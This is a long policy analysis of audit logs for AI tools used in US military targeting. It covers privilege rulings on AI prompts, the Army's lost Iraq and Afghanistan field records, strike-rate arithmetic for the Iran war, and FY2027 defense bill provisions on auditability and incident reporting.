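An agency that relies on one of these exemptions must still release any material it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Under the executive order, officials may not classify information to conceal a violation of law or to prevent embarrassment. The Department of Defense also tells classifiers to be ready to describe in writing, for FOIA requests and court cases, the specific damage that disclosure would cause. An agency claiming that a year of prompts is classified by compilation would therefore need to do more than cite the volume of prompts.

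The deliberative exemption protects advice and opinions that come before a decision, until the record is 25 years old. It protects facts less strongly, and how well it applies to a model's output is unsettled. A summary of a surveillance report looks factual, but the command could argue that choosing which facts to include was part of its deliberation.

Members of the public can also request a declassification review and appeal to an interagency panel, whose procedures ISOO revised in August 2026. Classifiers can normally keep information secret for at most 25 years, but information that would identify an informant can stay secret for longer. The cook's report might therefore stay classified long after the rest of the log is declassified.

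### Two rulings on prompts and privilege

On 10 February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results on whether exchanges with AI were protected from disclosure to the opposing party. In the first case, *United States v. Heppner*, an executive accused of defrauding investors, Bradley Heppner, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense after learning that he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, and Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them.

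Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that Claude was not a lawyer and that the exchanges weren't confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties. The purpose of the exchanges was harder to decide, but Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. If they had told him to use Claude, it might "arguably" have counted as their agent.

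The separate work product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it didn't cover Heppner's documents either, because it exists to protect lawyers' thinking and Heppner's lawyers hadn't requested the documents or supplied the strategy in them. He disagreed with a 2021 decision from his own district that had read the doctrine more broadly.

The other case is *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment dispute when the company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused, mainly because the company had asked too late. As an alternative ground, he held that the material was protected as work product. A person loses that protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one.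 Patti reasoned that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", so using them does not by itself waive the protection.

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. In one, agents had already seized a criminal defendant's papers under a warrant. The other applied a civil rule that expressly protects material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. Still, Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an emerging split over work product, in which a federal court in Colorado has agreed with the Michigan court.

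### Why a military lawyer is in a different position

Major A is a lawyer, the command is the client, and the purpose of the annotation is legal advice. If the exchange takes place on a government system whose supplier can't reuse the text, it is also far more confidential than Heppner's. The reasons Heppner's claim of attorney–client privilege failed therefore mostly don't apply to Major A. Major A's prompts and drafts are probably privileged to the extent that they reveal the command's confidences or the legal advice.

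*Warner* may help less than it seems to, because it protected material prepared for a lawsuit, and a lawyer advising on an imminent strike is usually not preparing for one. A planner who isn't a lawyer would normally have to rely on the deliberative exemption, unless a lawyer had directed the work. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* advises that such direction must be "genuine, documented, and meaningful". A log would be good evidence of that direction, so deleting the log could weaken a claim of privilege.

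Because the privilege belongs to the government, its use against the government's own investigators is limited. In 1998 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a White House lawyer could not rely on it to withhold evidence of possible crimes from a federal grand jury.

### Whether recording makes people less candid

Careful lawyers test bad arguments, so Major A might ask the tool for the best case that a clinic has lost its legal protection, to see how weak that case is. Years later, an investigator who read only the question could mistake it for a plan to attack the clinic. If Major A expects that, the safest course for Major A is not to ask, and the commander gets worse advice as a result. There is some evidence of this kind of effect among the public. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations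 about US surveillance.

Soldiers may behave differently, because they already work on monitored systems. The typed chats in the airstrike files that Azmat Khan obtained contain unguarded remarks, even though the military kept them. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows what people chose not to type.

The best reply to the objection is that privilege restricts who may read a document but doesn't permit anyone to destroy it. Heppner's lawyers listed the disputed documents, and prosecutors agreed not to inspect them until the judge had ruled. In Michigan, Patti privately read two internal investigation reports by the company's lawyers before deciding that Warner couldn't have them. Both procedures protected confidentiality while a judge tested the privilege claim, and both depended on the documents still existing. Similarly, the Presidential Records Act requires advice given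 to a president to be preserved but allows it to stay closed for up to 12 years after the president leaves office.

Commands could also limit how people use what they read in the logs. After a serious aircraft accident, the US military runs a safety investigation separately from the legal one. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use those witnesses' statements for discipline. A similar rule for prompts would let investigators find out how a warning disappeared without exposing an officer to punishment for asking the model an awkward question. Prosecutors would still need a way to obtain evidence of a crime, so the protection could not be absolute.

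Some officers won't trust these limits and will raise their doubts by telephone, as they could before language models existed. The log wouldn't include those doubts, but it would still contain the request for each draft and the draft itself, because an officer can't use the tool without leaving a record of both.

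## Strike tempo and the loss of field records in Iraq and Afghanistan

Even if software saves every request and draft, the military can still lose them before anyone needs them, as the Army did with many of its field records from Iraq and Afghanistan. Field records are a unit's day-to-day accounts of its operations, including reports on fighting, intelligence and battle damage, but not personnel or medical files. ProPublica's *Lost to History*, based on a 2012 investigation with The Seattle Times, used Army summaries to show that at least 15 brigades that served in Iraq between 2003 and 2008 had no field records on hand, and neither did at least five that served in Afghanistan. Another 62 units in Iraq and 10 in Afghanistan had some records, but too few for an adequate history.

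### Why the records disappeared

On 28 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, the deputy secretary of defense ordered the military to retain all its records of the war. By late October 2005, the Army's central records office had received no records from Iraq or Afghanistan. The office's job was to store what units sent, and its head told ProPublica that units didn't have to send anything.

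Some commanders had the records deleted on purpose. According to an Army presentation, V Corps, which oversaw all Army units in Iraq in 2005, ordered those units to wipe or destroy their hard drives before going home. The drives held classified information, and there was confusion about whether units could take it back to the United States. In 2009, a year after the Army issued new guidelines on safeguarding records, a Washington National Guard brigade was also ordered to erase its drives.

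Other records disappeared through neglect. A former records manager at Central Command said that with so much going on, "something just had to fall off the plate." The Army had cut its clerks and left the filing to officers. The Army and Central Command also disagreed about which of them should collect reports written after an operation.

In April 2010 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent a team of records managers to Baghdad. After five days, the team still didn't know how many records US forces in Iraq had, where the records were or what format they were in. Two team members from the National Archives wrote that only one of the offices they visited, the Army Corps of Engineers, had managed its records responsibly.

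The Army did not at first acknowledge to reporters that it had lost any records, but in July 2013 its secretary, John McHugh, admitted to Congress that some were missing, including nearly all those of the 82nd Airborne Division. ProPublica's *Army Says War Records Gap Is Real, Launches Recovery Effort* quotes the Army's explanation that its directives were "often overcome by other operational priorities". McHugh ordered every command to send whatever records it had to the Army's historians.

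Automatic logging would have helped with the shortage of clerks, but it wouldn't have saved the files on the wiped drives, which were already electronic. Those files needed a second copy stored elsewhere and one headquarters clearly responsible for keeping it, and an AI log needs both too.

### What the losses cost

In 2006, Christopher DeLara, an Army clerk who also served as a gunner on convoys in Baghdad, applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress. The Army had no record that he had been overseas. He won his claim in 2011, after a judge accepted an officer's testimony. By then he had divorced and been briefly homeless. Lorenzo Campbell, who hurt his knee during a rocket attack, waited four years for approval. The Washington National Guard told him that the records of the attack were classified and on computers left in Iraq.

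It is unclear how typical these cases are, because the Department of Veterans Affairs doesn't count the searches that find nothing. A department spokesperson said missing field records were not a major cause of delay. In 2010 the department began to accept a veteran's own account of combat stress if its medical examiner agreed. Field records remain useful for other injuries, and for families. ProPublica's *A Son Lost in Iraq, but Where Is the Casualty Report?* describes relatives of a dead soldier who were still waiting nine years later for a report the Army should have written.

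Reconstructing lost field records is slow, and the result is incomplete. Starting in 2007, Army historians went from base to base for more than two years and collected about 5.5 terabytes of data. A brigade could produce 500 gigabytes in a year, so they collected roughly what 11 brigades could produce in that time. Conrad Crane, who directed the Army's Military History Institute, feared that nobody would ever know clearly what had happened in the two wars.

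Field records can also answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. In 1999 reporters used them to help uncover the killing of civilians by US forces at No Gun Ri, South Korea, in 1950. Other reporters later used them to show that a supposed witness had not been there.

### One target every 86 seconds

The war with Iran began at a pace that seems to leave no time for recordkeeping. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Taking the round number, and supposing that each target required two minutes of manual recordkeeping,

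$$\frac{86{,}400\ \text{seconds}}{1{,}000\ \text{targets}} = 86.4\ \text{seconds per target}, \qquad 1{,}000 \times 2\ \text{minutes} = 33.3\ \text{staff hours}.$$

Other official figures fit this rate. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gives the same number for the first day. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that the military hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That leaves about 333 a day for the next three days, close to the 300 to 500 that CSIS gives for the later campaign. The White House total that Klare reports, 13,000 in 38 days, averages one target every four minutes and 13 seconds. These figures come from the government, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

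An average of one target every 86 seconds could come from 100 teams working in parallel, each taking two hours and 24 minutes per target, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. The first day's strikes involved carrier groups, bombers and thousands of personnel, according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*.

Much of the work had also happened before the war, since planners were working from Central Command's long-standing target list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that planning a day's air missions normally takes 72 hours. Staff could have completed the records for a listed target weeks earlier, when two minutes would hardly have mattered. They could also have checked the target then, although the outdated entry for the school in Minab shows that having time doesn't guarantee a check.

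Time pressure is real for targets that appear at short notice, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter. If 50 of the 1,000 targets were like this, recording them would take only 100 minutes in total, but any one of those two-minute delays might let a launcher fire. A rule for strike records should therefore treat such targets differently from a bunker that has been on the target list for five years.

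### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Even without urgent targets, 33 hours is a heavier burden on a small staff. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes exercises in which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven. A cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Dividing 33 hours equally gives about one minute per person in a staff of 2,000 and about 100 minutes per person in a staff of 20.

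This calculation combines two different situations. Probasco doesn't say that 20 people handled 1,000 targets in a day, and an exercise ends with shots at practice targets. But a fixed amount of paperwork takes up a larger share of the working day as software removes other work. A claim by Palantir, which makes Maven, illustrates this better, though the company is describing its own product. According to Rudaw, a Palantir executive said that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026. If the two weeks were 80 working hours, 33 hours of recordkeeping would add 42% to the job, compared with less than 0.1% in 2003.

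Army leaders want to go much faster still. Probasco reports a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target. If each decision took two minutes to record, about 33 people would have to keep records full time.

### Automatic capture and manual tasks

Most of an AI log takes none of this time, because the software already has the prompt, the retrieved sources, the model identifier and each draft, and can save them while the officer works. This is easier now that more of the work happens in one system, whose log could cover steps that would once have left traces in several. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Stanley said staff used to move information by hand between eight or nine systems and can now go from identifying a target to striking it in one.

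Other records require a person to stop and do something. The times below are assumptions, chosen to add up to the two minutes used above.

| Task | Time per target | Time for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Software saves prompts, sources, drafts and model identifier | None | None |
| Officer confirms three sources, at 20 seconds each | 60 seconds | 16.7 hours |
| Officer explains an edit in one sentence | 30 seconds | 8.3 hours |
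| Officer chooses a classification for the log entry | 30 seconds | 8.3 hours |
| Total | 2 minutes | 33.3 hours |

A command could cut this workload without losing much. The software could give each log entry the highest classification among its sources, and staff could leave any correction to that classification until somebody wants to share the entry. The software could ask for a reason only when an edit removes a warning or changes an estimate of civilian harm. If one in ten of the 1,000 targets needed a reason, writing the reasons would take 50 minutes. The total would fall to about 17.5 hours, nearly all of it spent confirming sources.

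Confirming sources is worth the interruption because it is also a check on the target. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a tool in which targeting officers confirm or reject additional data before it can be used in collateral damage checks. If the software logged each choice, officers would create the record as they worked. However, some officers will start clicking without reading when they have to confirm many items in a day.

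The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, has published a proposed procedure for authorizing strikes under very short deadlines. In its example, a commander has 90 seconds to authorize a strike recommended by a model, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The operator reads out the recommendation, the model's name, its confidence score and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each item. At ten seconds per target, this would take less than three hours for 1,000 targets. A microphone could record the exchange, and the commander would hear any doubts about the data before deciding.

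### Units with poor connections

A unit at the front may have no reliable link to headquarters, so its software would have to store the log locally and send it later. Much of the Iraq record was stored this way, on drives that units then erased. The safest design would keep the local copy and block any routine wipe until headquarters confirmed that it had received a matching copy. If the unit had to leave before sending everything, it could carry the encrypted drive home.

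The order of transmission matters on a slow link. At 64 kilobits per second, a 20-kilobyte exchange takes 2.5 seconds to send, while a 5-megabyte report takes more than ten minutes. The unit could send the latest hash first, then the text, then any sources headquarters didn't already have. If an explosion later destroyed the computer, the hash would at least prove that a log had existed, and any text already sent would survive.

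Commanders would still need to be able to destroy a device that the enemy was about to capture. Encryption reduces the risk that the enemy could read it, but an officer with a few minutes to evacuate may reasonably not trust encryption. If the device is destroyed, the unit loses any text it has not yet sent, so it should send the text at every opportunity rather than wait until the end of a tour.

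### The argument for speed

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders in an AI strategy memorandum that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He considers moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", which he doesn't define but presumably means models that don't quite do what people intend. The memorandum calls for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

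The memorandum doesn't mention recordkeeping. The board could probably waive a departmental rule that officers must explain their edits, but it could not waive the Federal Records Act's duty to document decisions. The 30-day target makes the model identifier more important, since a reviewer looking back over a year might have to tell a dozen models apart.

The strongest argument against extra procedure is that it could make decisions worse. An officer who spends two minutes explaining an edit has two minutes less to study recent imagery, so a recordkeeping rule could itself lead to civilian deaths. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. More paperwork would make that shortage worse. Delay can also kill people on the commander's own side. CSIS found that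 Iran's missile and drone launches declined rapidly after the first four days, though this doesn't show how much of the decline was due to fast targeting.

Experience in Iraq also supports this argument. Busy units ignored orders to keep records, and they would probably ignore a demanding rule about AI too. A reviewer might then mistake a partly completed log for a complete one. These are good reasons to keep manual steps few, but they hardly apply to text that the software saves automatically.

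### Warnings about human checking

Eight months after the memorandum, critics argued that the pace was already too fast. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch.

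The concern extends beyond human rights groups. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who founded Project Maven, asked at a Stanford workshop in June whether a thousand targets were "the right targets", according to The Next Web. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who want the military to use such systems more widely, warn that staff may check less themselves if they believe the software has already cross-checked everything.

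None of these warnings includes a measurement of how long officers spend on each target, and that time can't be calculated from the strike rate. A log could record it for every target in the campaign. Without such records, the department cannot answer even simpler questions. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

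### Correcting errors during a campaign

Logs can also save time while the fighting continues. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that changing weather had made one of Maven's algorithms less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. She doesn't mention logs, but a record of each result and the conditions at the time would have helped the developers find the pattern. In his memorandum, Hegseth asks for feedback from operators "within days not years".

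Suppose a change to a drafting tool's standing instructions makes it drop warnings about civilians, and nobody notices until staff have prepared annotations for 1,200 future strikes. Rechecking all of them at five minutes each would take 100 hours. If staff can see from the log that only 90 were prepared with the faulty instructions, they can hold back those 90 and recheck them in 7.5 hours. This saves 92.5 hours, nearly three times the 33 hours that manual recordkeeping would take for 1,000 targets, and it relies entirely on information the software captures automatically.

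The officers who write the annotations are the least likely to have time to run that search, so a command that wants to catch such errors during a campaign would need to assign it to someone else.

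## The fiscal 2027 defense bill and outside proposals for audit trails

A command can run that search only if its software has kept a log, and no federal statute clearly requires targeting software to keep one. In the months after the school strike in Minab, both houses of Congress considered provisions that could change this. The provisions are in competing versions of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. Congress does not appear to have passed a final version by early December 2026.

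### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Defense Department's main policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It governs autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It requires both to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

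The directive touches on recommendations, because a semi-autonomous weapon may point out possible targets to its operator and rank them. But a missile that ranks radar signals is very different from headquarters software that ranks database entries weeks before anyone chooses a weapon. The drafting tool in the hypothetical strike example doesn't fire weapons, so a lawyer could reasonably conclude that the directive doesn't apply to it.

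Better definitions of weapons probably wouldn't close this gap, because no ordinary definition of a weapon would include a program that writes legal paragraphs. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The directive may change regardless of what Congress does. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). That deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version.

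### Seven words on audit trails

Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as printed in May 2026, would extend the department's policies to software that only advises. It would give the secretary of defense one year after enactment to write rules for AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force. Its examples are operational planning, target development, weaponeering (choosing a weapon for a target) and recommendations to engage. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The committee and then the full House amended the bill after May, so the wording that passed in July may differ.

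A tool built to draft strike annotations would fall within the word "support", but a general chatbot might not, because the test is a system's intended use. If a planner asks GenAI.mil which of three bridges to strike first, the answer may influence a decision on force even though the department bought the portal mainly for office work. The policy must also set the "authorized operational use" of each category of system, so the secretary could use it to forbid staff to use unlogged tools for targeting.

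The section's only provision on audit trails requires the policy to include "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability". The department could satisfy this provision in very different ways.

| Word | A narrow reading | A reading that would help investigate Major A's annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | The supplier documents how it designed and tested the tool | The tool saves every prompt and unedited draft |
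| Traceability | The command can tell which tool produced a document | The tool links each draft to the version of Report 118 that the model received |
| Accountability | Colonel B's name is on the approval | The log also identifies who shortened the warning and who edited the result |

The narrow reading of "auditability" is plausible. The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and design documents. Those materials describe how engineers built a system, and an investigator could read all of them without learning what Major A typed into it.

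The section sets no retention period and doesn't specify who may read the logs. Congress would receive reports twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems and uses the department had approved, restricted or suspended. A report could therefore state that the drafting tool had passed its review without including any text the tool had written. The section also wouldn't settle whether logs are federal records. The new policies must be consistent with existing law, so an "auditable" tool could perhaps still clear its log after 90 days.

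There is a reasonable case for leaving the details to the department. A list of fields that works for a chatbot might not work for a team of AI agents, which can exchange thousands of messages without a person writing any of them. A planning tool at a rear headquarters and a laptop at the front may also need different rules. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight". But he worried that controls could constrain it unnecessarily and that officials might be slow to loosen them as the technology improved. His concern applies more to limits on what AI may do than to a requirement to save text.

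The department's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that no statute sets, which is a reason to put at least a few fields in the law itself. If Congress asks only for "appropriate" rules and the department then writes a list of fields, the board could probably waive one, such as the retrieved sources, and argue that what remained was still appropriate. It could not waive a field that Congress had named.

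### Thirty days to deploy a model

Section 1512 would write into law Defense Secretary Hegseth's goal of getting new AI systems to users within 30 days of public release. It would also require a registry that tracks each system's version history, performance, security status and compliance. The registry becomes more necessary when models are replaced quickly. If five suppliers each released a new model every two months and the department adopted them all, a reviewer looking back over two years would have 60 models to consider when identifying the one used for a document.

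A registry would narrow these down but would not replace a model identifier in the log. Suppose Major A's log held only the requested name, "drafter-latest", and the registry showed that version 2.3 had replaced version 2.2 on 6 March, the day of the annotation. Without the hour of the change, nobody could tell which version had answered at 14:05. Even the hour would not be enough if the supplier had moved users over gradually. If the log instead recorded "drafter 2.3" but there were no registry, the reviewer would have no record of how that version had performed or whether it had passed its security review.

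The registry might not include Major A's tool. It covers only "enterprise" platforms, which the bill defines as those managed centrally for use by several parts of the department "rather than for a single program, system, or mission application". GenAI.mil clearly qualifies. A tool that drafts only strike annotations probably doesn't. Maven is harder to classify, because every combatant command has it but uses it for a particular kind of work.

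The reporting duties also favor speed. Under section 1512, the department must measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update AI systems, and report each year on its progress toward the 30-day goal. It doesn't have to measure whether the registry is complete. An office that Congress judges by how quickly it deploys systems has a reason to fill in the registry later, when people may have forgotten the details. The section also doesn't require anyone to keep old versions working.

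The fiscal 2026 defense law already requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. These assessments help in choosing a model, but they measure its performance on tests. A model that keeps a warning in 99 of 100 test summaries may still drop one from a summary used in a real decision, and only a log of that exchange would show the omission.

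### Incident reports that depend on existing logs

Section 1501 would create a department-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include an AI system operating in a way that "could have resulted in significant unintended operational, safety, or security harm" under reasonably foreseeable circumstances, even if no one was hurt. The model's output describing the annex as "empty at night" would arguably qualify even though Major A deleted it. The Minab strike is a less certain case. If Maven correctly displayed an outdated entry, the department could argue that the failure was in the database rather than the AI.

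The program must have a way to give its staff "timely access" to relevant logs, system data and model information. This would help staff obtain existing logs, but the section doesn't require anyone to create or keep them.

For the most serious incidents, those that need a department-wide response, the department would have to write a corrective plan and verify any fixes before the system goes back into use. An annual report to Congress from 2027 to 2031 would give the number of incidents and describe recurring problems. The report would have to be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, so it could become the best public evidence of how often military AI goes wrong.

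The usefulness of the numbers would depend on how staff interpret "significant". If one in a thousand of the 57 million prompts GenAI.mil had handled by May 2026 had produced a reportable error, the program would have received 57,000 reports, most of them about trivial matters. If one in a hundred of the 13,000 targets in the Iran war had involved such an error, there would have been 130 reports, which a small office could read properly. A separate, lower threshold for targeting tools would make sense, because a dropped warning matters much more in targeting than in a travel policy.

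The department would not be allowed to punish people who report incidents in good faith "on the basis of that report alone". But if Major A reported the model's mistake and the log then showed that Major A's own correction also left out the displaced families, a commander could try to discipline the major based on the log. An officer who foresees this may choose not to report anything, so the protection would work better if it also covered the logs, as the rules for aircraft safety investigations cover witness statements.

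### The Senate committee's record of "data and logic"

The bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June instead contains a framework that would require systems to "maintain records of target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association's summary. This is the most specific record-keeping duty in either bill. Systems would also have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and give their controllers adequate monitoring data. A separate repository would collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

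According to the Arms Control Association, most of the committee's language follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts taken from one by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly, a Democrat, had introduced his bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), in the U.S. Senate on 4 June, and O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe how he added a provision on the same theme to the defense bill. The committee's language would also put the directive's existing review process into law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would prohibit using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment or to launch nuclear weapons. Kelly voted against the whole bill because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the Iran war.

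"Target selection data" presumably includes the reports and images that a system used, so the duty could preserve the most useful evidence in a case like Minab, where the age of the source mattered more than the prompt. "Logic" is harder to record. A program that follows written rules can store the rule it applied, such as "rank air defense sites above supply depots". A language model calculates its answer from billions of numbers, and an investigator could not make sense of a copy of that calculation. Clark makes this objection to oversight of planning software in general, calling the AI a black box whose decisions are almost impossible to understand. The department might store the model's written reasoning instead, but that reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer.

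Clark's objection applies much more to the word "logic" than to keeping records. He also points out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. When software replaces most of them, the military loses people who could check the plan and later describe how it was made, so it has a stronger reason to save whatever the software can save.

It is less clear that the Senate's duty would reach Major A's annotation. The stated purpose of Kelly's bill is to set requirements for "autonomous weapon systems", and a duty to provide fail-safe mechanisms and manual control suits a drone better than a drafting tool. Even if the framework covers decision-support software, a lawyer's annotation normally comes after somebody has selected the target. The House text covers decision-support software more clearly but leaves record-keeping to the secretary.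 A final law that combined the House's scope with the Senate's duty to keep the data would be stronger than either version.

Someone would also have to test whether the logging worked. The Senate bill assigns the department's operational test office to check that systems function as expected. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

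The Senate bill also includes a "Records retention requirement" in section 929, but its heading does not indicate that it concerns AI. The two bills number their sections separately, and in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), section 1513 deals with parts for intercontinental missiles.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, after voting down the terms for debating it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House also attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility, which gave senators another reason to resist.

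The bill had more trouble in the Senate, where a motion to begin moving toward a vote got 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* attributes the defeat to anger at the administration's handling of the war, not to the AI provisions. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's.

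This delay is less alarming than it looks, because the president signed the defense bill in the second half of December in each of the last five years. In some of those years, leaders of the two committees negotiated the final text without the Senate passing its own version. Since fiscal 1977, though, Congress has enacted the bill an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, which begins on 1 October, and 5 December was day 65. Negotiators could keep the Senate bill's requirement to record target selection data, adopt the House bill's seven words, or drop both. If they do not finish before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both bills lapse.

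A law signed in late December would not immediately affect most logs. The House version would give the department until late December 2027 to write its policy and would not require it to suspend any operation in the meantime.

### What outside proposals would preserve

Groups outside Congress have asked for more. In their memo on decision-support systems, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for the department to preserve models' written reasoning along with other logs. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the fiscal 2027 bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations.

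Guardrails and logs serve different purposes. A rule that a human must approve every strike would not have preserved the model's first draft about the displaced families, since Colonel B did approve the annotation. Even a perfect log would not have stopped the strike. A useful test of each proposal is therefore whether it would have let an investigator find the warning later. The table includes two rules already in force because Congress could copy their wording.

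| Proposal or rule | What it would preserve | Could an investigator find the warning in the first draft? |
|---|---|---|
| House section 1513 | Whatever the secretary considers appropriate | Only if the secretary required drafts |
| House section 1512 | Version history of shared AI systems | No |
| House section 1501 | Nothing new, but it opens existing logs to incident staff | Only if the tool had saved the draft |
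| Senate committee framework | Target selection data and logic | Perhaps in Report 118, less likely in the draft |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Written reasoning and other logs | Yes, if the logs included drafts |
| Army memorandum of 2025 | All user interactions | Yes |
| California's police-reporting law | The first draft, its user and the footage | Yes, but not the request to shorten it |

The Army's rule is the best of those compared here, but it is also the most burdensome to apply literally. California's rule is much narrower, but Congress could adopt its retention period. For a strike, that would mean keeping the log as long as the target folder. The period should be long in any case, because military law sets no time limit on murder charges.

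None of the three House sections specifies who should hold the logs. A command needs its own copy, but an inquiry may have to investigate that command. The official in charge of the incident program could hold an outside copy of each log's latest hash. Because that official would report to the secretary of defense, this would protect the logs better against tampering by a command than by the department itself. The inspector general would be a more independent choice.

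The Pentagon does not appear to have published any objection to the audit provisions. Its general argument for speed is a reason to avoid extra paperwork, but hardly a reason to avoid the automatic recording that the table's more useful rules require. The department could more plausibly object that a single store of prompts and drafts would attract spies, or that fixed fields would soon be out of date. Congress could meet both objections by requiring the department to keep the prompts, sources, model identifier and unedited drafts for any document that justifies a strike, while letting it choose the storage network and format.
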